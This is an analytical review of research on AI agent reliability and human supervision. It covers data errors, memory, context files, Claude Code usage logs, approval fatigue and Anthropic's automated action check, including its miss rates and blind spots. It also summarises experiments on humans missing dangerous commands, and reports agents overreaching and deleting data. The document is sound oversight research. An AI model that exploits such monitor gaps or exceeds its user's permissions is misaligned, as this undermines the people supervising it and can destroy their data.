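An agent can also go wrong with accurate data if it misunderstands what the data means. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales database with a table called "ActivityHistory". If someone asks how many sales activities each account has, an agent that relies on table names might count the rows in "ActivityHistory", but that table contains only a log of changes. The activities are in two other tables, "Task" and "Event".

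*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) found many mistakes of this kind in a test on real scientific data. Agents received the data, paper and analysis code from eight studies of brain activity in mice. They had to convert each dataset into a common format so that a simple program could learn to use the brain activity to predict what the mouse was doing. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each attempted every dataset three times.

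All 48 runs produced a file that the prediction program could use, but only 11 passed every automatic comparison with the researchers' own conversion. The comparisons penalized agents for using seconds where the researchers had used minutes, although this made no difference to the task. They could also miss serious errors. In one run, an agent divided time into such long intervals that much of the detail in the brain activity was lost, yet the prediction program scored better than it did with the researchers' version.

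Two people therefore rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions by hand. The first rater judged 13% of them incorrect or concerning, about three per run, so agents got most steps right but rarely got a whole conversion right. Agents guessed what a variable meant from its name, or assumed a dataset followed a common convention, without checking the paper and code they had been given. They also chose the wrong trials or brain cells to include. Few of the mistakes were failures to get the code working.

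Agents did no better on datasets in a standard format or from large, carefully maintained collections. They often opened the raw files instead of using the official software for reading those collections. Eight datasets are too few to show that standard formats don't help, but even in a standard format, the meaning of each column can depend on whoever named it.

### Finding the right records

One remedy is to give the agent better records, usually through retrieval. In the most common method, software divides documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the request to the agent's context window. Ang and colleagues point out that this discards useful structure. For instance, passages from a long conversation may not show who said what, or in which order.

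Their own system uses agents to turn the source into a database. Given months of conversation between two people, it might create tables for events, hobbies and relationships and fill them from the dialogue. An agent that needs to know how one speaker relaxes can then look up that person's hobbies. On a benchmark of such conversations, the system was about as accurate as a leading model given the entire dialogue, while using only about a tenth of the text. It was also 16% more accurate than a leading system based on passages. These are the developers' own figures for a system they are promoting.

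Retrieval is much harder when nobody knows which source contains the answer. Ang and colleagues built a test with more than 1,000 questions and about 40 million documents from Wikipedia and the US government's open-data site. On average, a question required facts from about eight documents. None of seven leading models answered more than 23% of the questions correctly, mostly because they failed to find the right datasets. For this kind of work, better search would probably help more than better reasoning.

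### Dates, sources and gates

Another remedy is to mark each record with its source and date. This takes little work, and an agent can't judge a record's age without the date. But neither AgentCheck nor Besanson's experiment compared the same agent with and without such marks, so neither measured their benefit. The population example suggests that marking alone isn't enough, since three of the five agents ignored the year even though they had it.

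A gate is ordinary software that checks a record before the agent can act on it, so it doesn't depend on the agent noticing a fault. Besanson's gate checked, among other things, whether a record was too old, lacked a required field or contradicted another source. When it found a fault, it could replace the value with one from a store of approved data, leaving the original record unchanged.

Besanson tested the gate on eight kinds of fault, with 100 cases of each. It caught every case of five kinds, including old prices, and none of the other three. A checker that could read the records but not their metadata caught none of the old prices. With the gate, the average loss from old prices fell from $134 to about zero, but losses varied so much between orders that the $134 could have been due to chance.

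Across all the faults, the gate recovered −4% of the losses, while Besanson had predicted at least 80%. The main reason was that the gate had no rule for unannounced changes in the units of a price, which accounted for 83% of the money that could have been saved. Excluding that kind of fault raises the recovery to 62%.

A gate therefore protects only against faults that someone has thought of, which may not include the most damaging one. It also relies on correct metadata. When Besanson deliberately damaged the metadata, the gate caught 67% of the faults it was built to catch, down from 83%.

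### Making the agent check again

An agent, or its harness, can also recheck information before acting on it. The simplest way is to repeat the request. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, Llama, and tested it on the same faults:

| Fault | Passed without repairs (of 10) | Passed with retries (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 |
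| Old data | 4 | 3 |
| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 |

Retries worked so well on refused permissions because the program introduced each fault into only one call, so the second attempt got the true answer. A real system would usually refuse again. Retries did little for the silent faults, since a database that holds an old figure returns the same figure however often the agent queries it. Combining retries with other repairs raised the score for empty results to seven but did not help with the other three silent faults. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the same agent without repairs passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 in this one.

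Comparing independent sources is a more useful check. In early trials, Zhang and Branson noticed that agents skipped even basic checks, such as confirming that the number of trials in the data matched the number in the paper. So they wrote a prompt that required agents to compare the paper, code and data, record what they found in a worksheet, and convert a small sample first. They later tested it against a minimal prompt and a revised version that addressed the mistakes they had seen.

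More detailed prompts and newer models both improved the results. The best combination, Opus 5 with the revised prompt, averaged 91%, though some runs still contained errors. That average probably overstates how well the prompt would work on new data, because Zhang and Branson tested it on the same eight datasets whose errors had guided the revision.

Asking a second agent to check the work was less successful. Without the researchers' reference conversions, Claude caught 28% of the mistakes that the first human rater found, and Codex caught 56%. About two-thirds or more of their warnings were false alarms. With the reference conversions, they caught 72% and 86%, but a scientist who already has a correct conversion doesn't need an agent to produce one.

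Zhang and Branson also recommend that scientists publish working code that loads and analyses their data. An agent could run the code to see how the scientists interpreted each variable, which is more reliable than guessing from its name. The advice is sensible but untested. All the agents in the study had the original analysis code and still made these mistakes, and the study did not compare them with agents that lacked it.

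### Instruction files for coding agents

Two experiments with coding agents show that extra information doesn't always help. More than 60,000 public software projects include a file, often called AGENTS.md, with a description of the project and instructions for agents working on it. Developers write the file themselves or have an agent generate it.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 438 programming tasks, with and without files like AGENTS.md. Files written by agents lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one benchmark and 2% on the other. Files written by developers, available for 138 of the tasks, raised it by 2.4%. All three differences are small enough to be chance. The agent-written files also increased the cost of a run by at least 20%.

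The agents did follow the instructions. They explored more of the project and ran more tests, which explains the higher cost, but the extra work seldom led to a correct solution they would otherwise have missed. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for unusual rules an agent couldn't guess, and that general project descriptions don't help. The study may underestimate the files' value, because the researchers had replaced vague task descriptions with detailed ones for the 138 tasks from projects with developer-written files. The agents therefore needed less background information than they would in ordinary work.

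In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran agents on each task three times with no context file, three times with the whole file, and three times with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of runs with no file and 56% in each of the other two conditions. Codex succeeded in 59% of runs with no file, 57% with the whole file, and 53% with the reference pages. None of these differences was larger than chance would produce.

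Khatri then examined runs that had narrowly failed and found that the agents had lacked skill, not information. In one task, a program needed to renew its login token before the token expired. The agent instead made the program retry after a failure, a design mistake unrelated to knowledge of the project. The study is small, with 17 tasks from three projects, and Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

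The files may still save time. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished in about a quarter less time. These results come from five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

Context may matter more when an agent has to follow a company's rules. A coding agent can learn a lot about a project by reading the code, but an agent serving a bank's customers has to be told the bank's refund policy. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports that changing an agent's instructions and background information strongly affected its reliability in simulated healthcare and finance work. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, a company connected with the evaluation software used in the study, so the finding needs independent confirmation.

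### Memory as a source of bad data

Agents also create data, because many of them save notes for later runs. In the simulated shops and the AI Village, false notes made mistakes persist for weeks or months. Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, found some early evidence that companies face the same problem. They interviewed 16 people at nine organisations about data quality between April and June 2026.

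One of them, a data and AI architect, described a coding agent whose memory had become corrupted. It gave strange answers until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the project's code. Nothing was wrong with the original data, so checking it would not have revealed the fault. The interviews also suggest that companies have not made anyone responsible for agents' memories. A customer database usually has an owner who decides who can change it and how long to keep each record, but the notes an agent writes about the same customers may not have one.

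Only three of the 16 interviewees discussed agent memory in depth, and nine worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, where agents were still new. The interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Some of the other remedies could apply to memory too. A harness could attach a date and source to each note, and a gate could block expired notes. Gopinath and colleagues did not test either.

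### The runs that models learn from

Developers can also improve a model's training data. To teach a model to work as an agent, they often train it on transcripts of successful runs. They can collect thousands of these automatically or choose a small number carefully.

In *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue for the second approach. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks, repeating each until a run succeeded. The researchers then trained an existing model, GLM-4.5, on transcripts of the successful runs. For comparison, they trained copies of the same model on three larger collections and tested them all on AgencyBench, a benchmark of long tasks.

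| Added training data | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |
| Transcripts from another coding benchmark | 260 | 29.2 |
| Web-browsing agents | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| Coding agents | 10,000 | 47.8 |

Two of the larger collections made the model worse than it had been with no added training, so more data is not always better. But careful selection probably does not explain all of LIMI's advantage. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, and the LIMI transcripts came from the same software environment that the researchers used for the test. The subjects were also similar. The paper's example of a request is to build the board game Gomoku, and one of the ten test tasks is the same. On other benchmarks, without that environment, the LIMI model averaged 50.0 and the original model 48.7.

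The collections differ in subject and origin as well as size. A fairer test of selection would be to train one model on 78 carefully chosen runs and another on 78 random runs from the same source.

The study had models attempt each task in two customer-service benchmarks four times and scored them on the share of attempts that succeeded. That score doesn't show whether a model solves the same tasks every time, so it is still an open question whether better training data makes agents more consistent.

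Developers hand part of the work of choosing training data to models. An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described how a team finds mislabelled driving data. The team trains a model on all the labelled data, then looks for examples where the model's answer is far from the label. This finds errors that nobody would have time to look for by hand. However, if the same mistake appears throughout the labels, the model will learn it and this method will miss it.

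Narrow training may also make agents less likely to use information they didn't expect. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) tested whether agents use such information by placing solutions to their tasks where they could find them. Agents regularly found the solutions and ignored them. Training a model on examples that closely matched the test made it even less likely to use what it found.

### Whether good data makes agents predictable

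An agent can be entirely predictable with bad data. This is a difficulty for the common claim that agents behave predictably if they have good data, which some of these experiments can test. Besanson wrote a formula that calculated the best order for whatever price the agent saw. The formula used no information about which model was ordering, yet its predictions of how often faulty prices would lead to harmful orders were within 1.5 percentage points on average. Anyone who knew the price was wrong could have foreseen the result, but a user who didn't know would be surprised.

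Agents can also produce inconsistent results from the same good data. In Zhang and Branson's study, every run on a given dataset started with identical files and instructions, but more than 20% of the subtasks received different grades across an agent's three runs. For about 5%, the grades ranged from incorrect to a full match with the reference. Better files might have prevented some of the wrong guesses about variable names, but the agent sometimes made the right choice with the files it had.

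Good data also has no effect if the agent doesn't use it, and the transcripts of failed runs show that agents often didn't. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* reports that better prompts, different tools and more reasoning time all reduced the problem, but that even the best combination did not eliminate it.

Finally, data doesn't specify what an agent is supposed to achieve. In a pilot for the ordering experiment, Besanson gave the same model two sets of instructions. With the simple instructions, its orders barely responded to the price, even when the price was correct. When the instructions explained how to calculate the best order, its orders followed the price almost exactly. Old prices harmed only the agent with the detailed instructions, because the other barely used prices.

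Unlike that task, "Run this shop at a profit" has no correct answer that someone could put into the instructions. The customer records Anthropic added to its shop could show the agent what each person had bought, but not how generous to be when a customer asked for a discount.

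## How people supervise agents in practice

An agent that doesn't know how large a discount to offer can ask someone, and a person watching can correct it. Most benchmarks leave people out, so evidence on how often either happens has to come from usage logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, some in Claude Code and some in other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. Claude classified much of the material because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

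### From approving to interrupting

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

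Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one when prompted, so they seldom need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt it as it works. This explanation fits both figures, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their turns may also be longer, which would raise the number of interruptions per turn even if they interrupted no more often per hour.

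The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. Turn length rose gradually, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits and improvements to the product contributed. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

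Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. On average, each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. That much text takes about ten minutes to read, so most users probably didn't read all of it.

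Users who knew more about the task delegated more. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions, and each message from a novice led to about five. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Expertise may well help people recover from an agent's problems, but Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore have made its user look more expert.

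In other companies' software, people supervised agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. In the February study, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Of the roughly one million calls in the sample, 0.8%, or nearly 8,000, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

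### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reasons on each side were as follows:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply missing technical details | 32% |
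| To collect test results or other data about a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When an agent asks which approach to take, it leaves the decision to the user, which many people want on a broad task. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. An agent also has to notice that it is missing something before it can ask. The agents in the transcript studies often treated guesses as facts, which gave them no reason to stop.

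### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people click through prompts without reading them.

Many users had found ways to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which lets an agent do almost anything Python can do. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

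However, the approval rate does not prove that users were inattentive. If 97 of every 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a careful user will also approve 97 of them. Anthropic says most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. To tell whether users were careless, Anthropic would need to know how many of the prompts a careful person would have refused.

The comparison with plans is only suggestive, because a user may reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach, while few people have a preference about a single file command. Still, the 39% shows that users often consider plans closely enough to object. This fits the finding that they keep most decisions about what to do, and it suggests that approving plans is a better use of their attention than responding to a long series of prompts.

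Logs record that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they read or understood the command. The common reasons for interruptions in the table don't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so. Logs also don't show whether an interruption prevented harm. To find out, researchers would have to let a copy of the agent continue from the same point, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it replayed its worst run. Controlled experiments can test attention more directly, because the researchers know which command is dangerous. Anthropic commissioned one with 1,053 paid testers.

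### An automated check becomes the default

Partly because of these figures, Anthropic stopped asking most users to approve each action. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans used auto mode, which checks actions automatically, unless the user or company had chosen a different setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on those plans the following week. Companies on Enterprise plans would get notice before the change reached them.

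Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes auto mode's original design. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model, which first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

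Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old working copies of the code), and the agent tries to delete the ones on a shared server. The check blocks the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and prompts the agent to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

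In early tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. When the check missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since given the check more information about the systems it protects. On a set of artificial attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that test is too different from real use to show how many real overreaches the check now misses.

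Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference is encouraging, but users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work. The safety systems may also have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, which would lower that mode's percentage.

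The payroll company Gusto found that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions. This is weaker evidence that the check is useful than Anthropic suggests, because false alarms alone could produce a figure that high. A typical session has about four turns of ten actions each. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, independently of one another, false alarms would affect about 15% of such sessions.

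The check also doesn't protect against bad data. It doesn't receive what the agent's tools return, so it can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a database from one it made up. If the user had authorised a stock order, the check would allow it even if the agent used last year's price. Edits inside the project skip the check, so it won't detect that the agent has fixed the wrong thing.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and has said that the check cannot simply replace careful human review. The advice is sound, but users must know in advance which jobs are high-stakes. The PocketOS deletion, for instance, happened during a routine job.

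### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They distinguish five levels:

| System | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
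| Tool call | How to use a tool, including its inputs | Which tools the program uses |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, when, how, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

One argument is that several actions can together cause harm that nobody planned for, even if each may look safe. Limits that people set in advance cover only the situations they thought of, and an agent that writes its own code can keep creating new ones. Errors and inconsistencies can also compound as the agent makes more of the decisions. People are also more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right.

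Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports human control, but those people had independent evidence to check. Someone who sees only the command an agent is about to run may have nothing to compare it with.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or that highly capable autonomous systems could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system with general human-level intelligence. They find no clear benefit that requires giving up all control.

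Their proposal is less clear about what it would prohibit. Coding agents write and run new programs every day, which would put them at the top level of the table. But elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent confined to a test environment does not fit that definition. On this reading, the proposal is mainly that people should set limits an agent can't remove. Such limits are easier to defend than a ban on agents that write code, and the incidents at Replit and PocketOS support them.

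Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. A person who reviews an assistant's suggestions can discard the bad ones, which helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their errors. Without a reviewer, each error takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the other 10% could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use, and warn that good scores could also become an excuse to deploy an agent too early.

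The usage records make this distinction less clear. The same Claude Code installation is an assistant for a user who reads every command and close to an unattended agent for one who approves them all without looking. A company deciding how reliable an agent must be should therefore consider how its employees actually supervise it, since they may check less than the official procedure requires.

The main argument for giving agents more freedom is that models can do more than people let them. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang". Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI also say that models can do more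 than people ask of them. All three companies sell AI systems and gain when customers delegate more.

Anthropic's comparison with METR's results only weakly supports the claim. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures human working time, and an agent might finish the same task in an hour or so. An agent that fails a task half the time is also poorly suited to doing it unsupervised. The internal figures are better evidence, though newer models came out during the same months and could explain both changes.

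Frequent prompts also take up developers' time. A developer can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Among customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, those who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. They may have been more productive anyway, and the number of changes doesn't measure their quality. But an agent that needs constant attention saves less work, and if frequent prompts also lead people to stop reading them, the interruptions add little safety.

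How much freedom it is reasonable to give an agent depends on whether someone can undo its mistakes. Watching the agent and interrupting it when necessary suits most programming, because people can test a change and reverse it before release. An action like the near-instant deletion at PocketOS needs a check beforehand or a limit on the agent's access.

### What European law will require

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The European Union's AI Act does not generally require such approval. Its rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. Article 14 could cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not an ordinary coding assistant.

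The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
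- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The last requirement is harder to meet for an agent than for a program that only gives advice. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may be worse than letting it finish or never starting the move. Stopping it safely may therefore require a way to undo the steps already taken.

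The article does require approval in one area, the remote identification of people by biometric data such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control where the law considers this disproportionate.

Under the EU AI Act, human oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after other safeguards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the Act has separate requirements for matters such as data governance, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. Article 14, which covers human oversight, does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch for oversight to count as effective. A company could provide a stop button, clear displays and training on automation bias, and still have an overseer who approves nearly everything.

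These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that technical standards and the national bodies needed to assess compliance were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and lifts, begin on 2 August 2028. Until then, companies can decide how closely a person must watch such an agent, subject to other laws.

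## Experiments on whether human supervisors catch errors

A stop button only helps if the supervisor notices that something is wrong. Researchers can measure how often people miss a mistake by planting one and counting how many people catch it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused commands as prompts appeared. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

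Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated action check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed (about 5%). Together, a tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early on.

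The code was unfamiliar to the testers, which made it harder to judge what a command would destroy, and they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But knowing you are being evaluated should also encourage care, and real threats are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the check the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused in this trial. The exact gap is therefore uncertain for ordinary users, but even tripling the 13.6% catch rate would leave most dangerous commands approved.

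Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use rather than an artificial setting, and the results were consistent with the experiments. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The manually approved sessions did worse at every level of severity, but users had chosen the mode themselves, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

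### Habit, trust and prompts that show too little

Approval fatigue develops as prompts accumulate, but automation bias can affect even the first decision, because someone who expects the agent to be right has little reason to look closely. The two are hard to separate in practice because a long series of harmless requests tires people and also gives them reason to trust the agent.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews made over several months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient toward all code.

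Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who approves code has less to explain than one who asks for changes, so comments would probably fall as approvals rose, whatever the cause. The agents were also updated during the study, so their code may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against better code being the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

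*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe if attention is limited. Anthropic's figures give a rough illustration. Suppose a session contains one dangerous command. A user who sees every command and reaches the dangerous one after 50 prompts has about a 5% chance of refusing it. If a filter shows the user only a few suspicious commands, the user is still fresh and has about a 17% chance of refusing the dangerous one when it appears. If the filter includes it only half the time, the overall chance is about 8.5%.

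Many approval prompts are also hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

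People's reports of how carefully they check are unreliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid close attention to permission requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, most of whom knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents. Those who did were no more likely to review closely. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of seven types of action.

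### Confident reviews of faulty code

A person can approve a prompt in a second, so haste might explain many of the misses in Anthropic's trial. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let people decide when they had checked enough. Each of the 36 participants had six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two others, with a comment that pointed out the fault, and contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect, in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

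In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but a participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but they misread it in five of those. The agents in the transcript studies also sometimes carried on despite having the evidence.

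The researchers also tried to detect lapses with smart glasses that recorded where participants looked and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither reliably distinguished the tasks where people caught a defect from those where they missed it. Time spent on the task was a clearer sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though repairing the code may account for part of the difference.

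Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

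The results could understate or overstate how often supervisors catch errors in ordinary work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not deserve as much effort. But the agent's code was faulty in four of every six tasks, which should have made participants more alert to errors.

### Rules that people write in advance

If people judge badly in the moment, deciding beforehand might help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its task. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond it.

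One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model screened the actions first, allowing eight automatically and passing ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approving each action | Automated review first | Rules written in advance |
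|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. "Allow" rules let through only 15 more. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action and no necessary one, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants were also asked about 56 actions that they had said, before the simulation, the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

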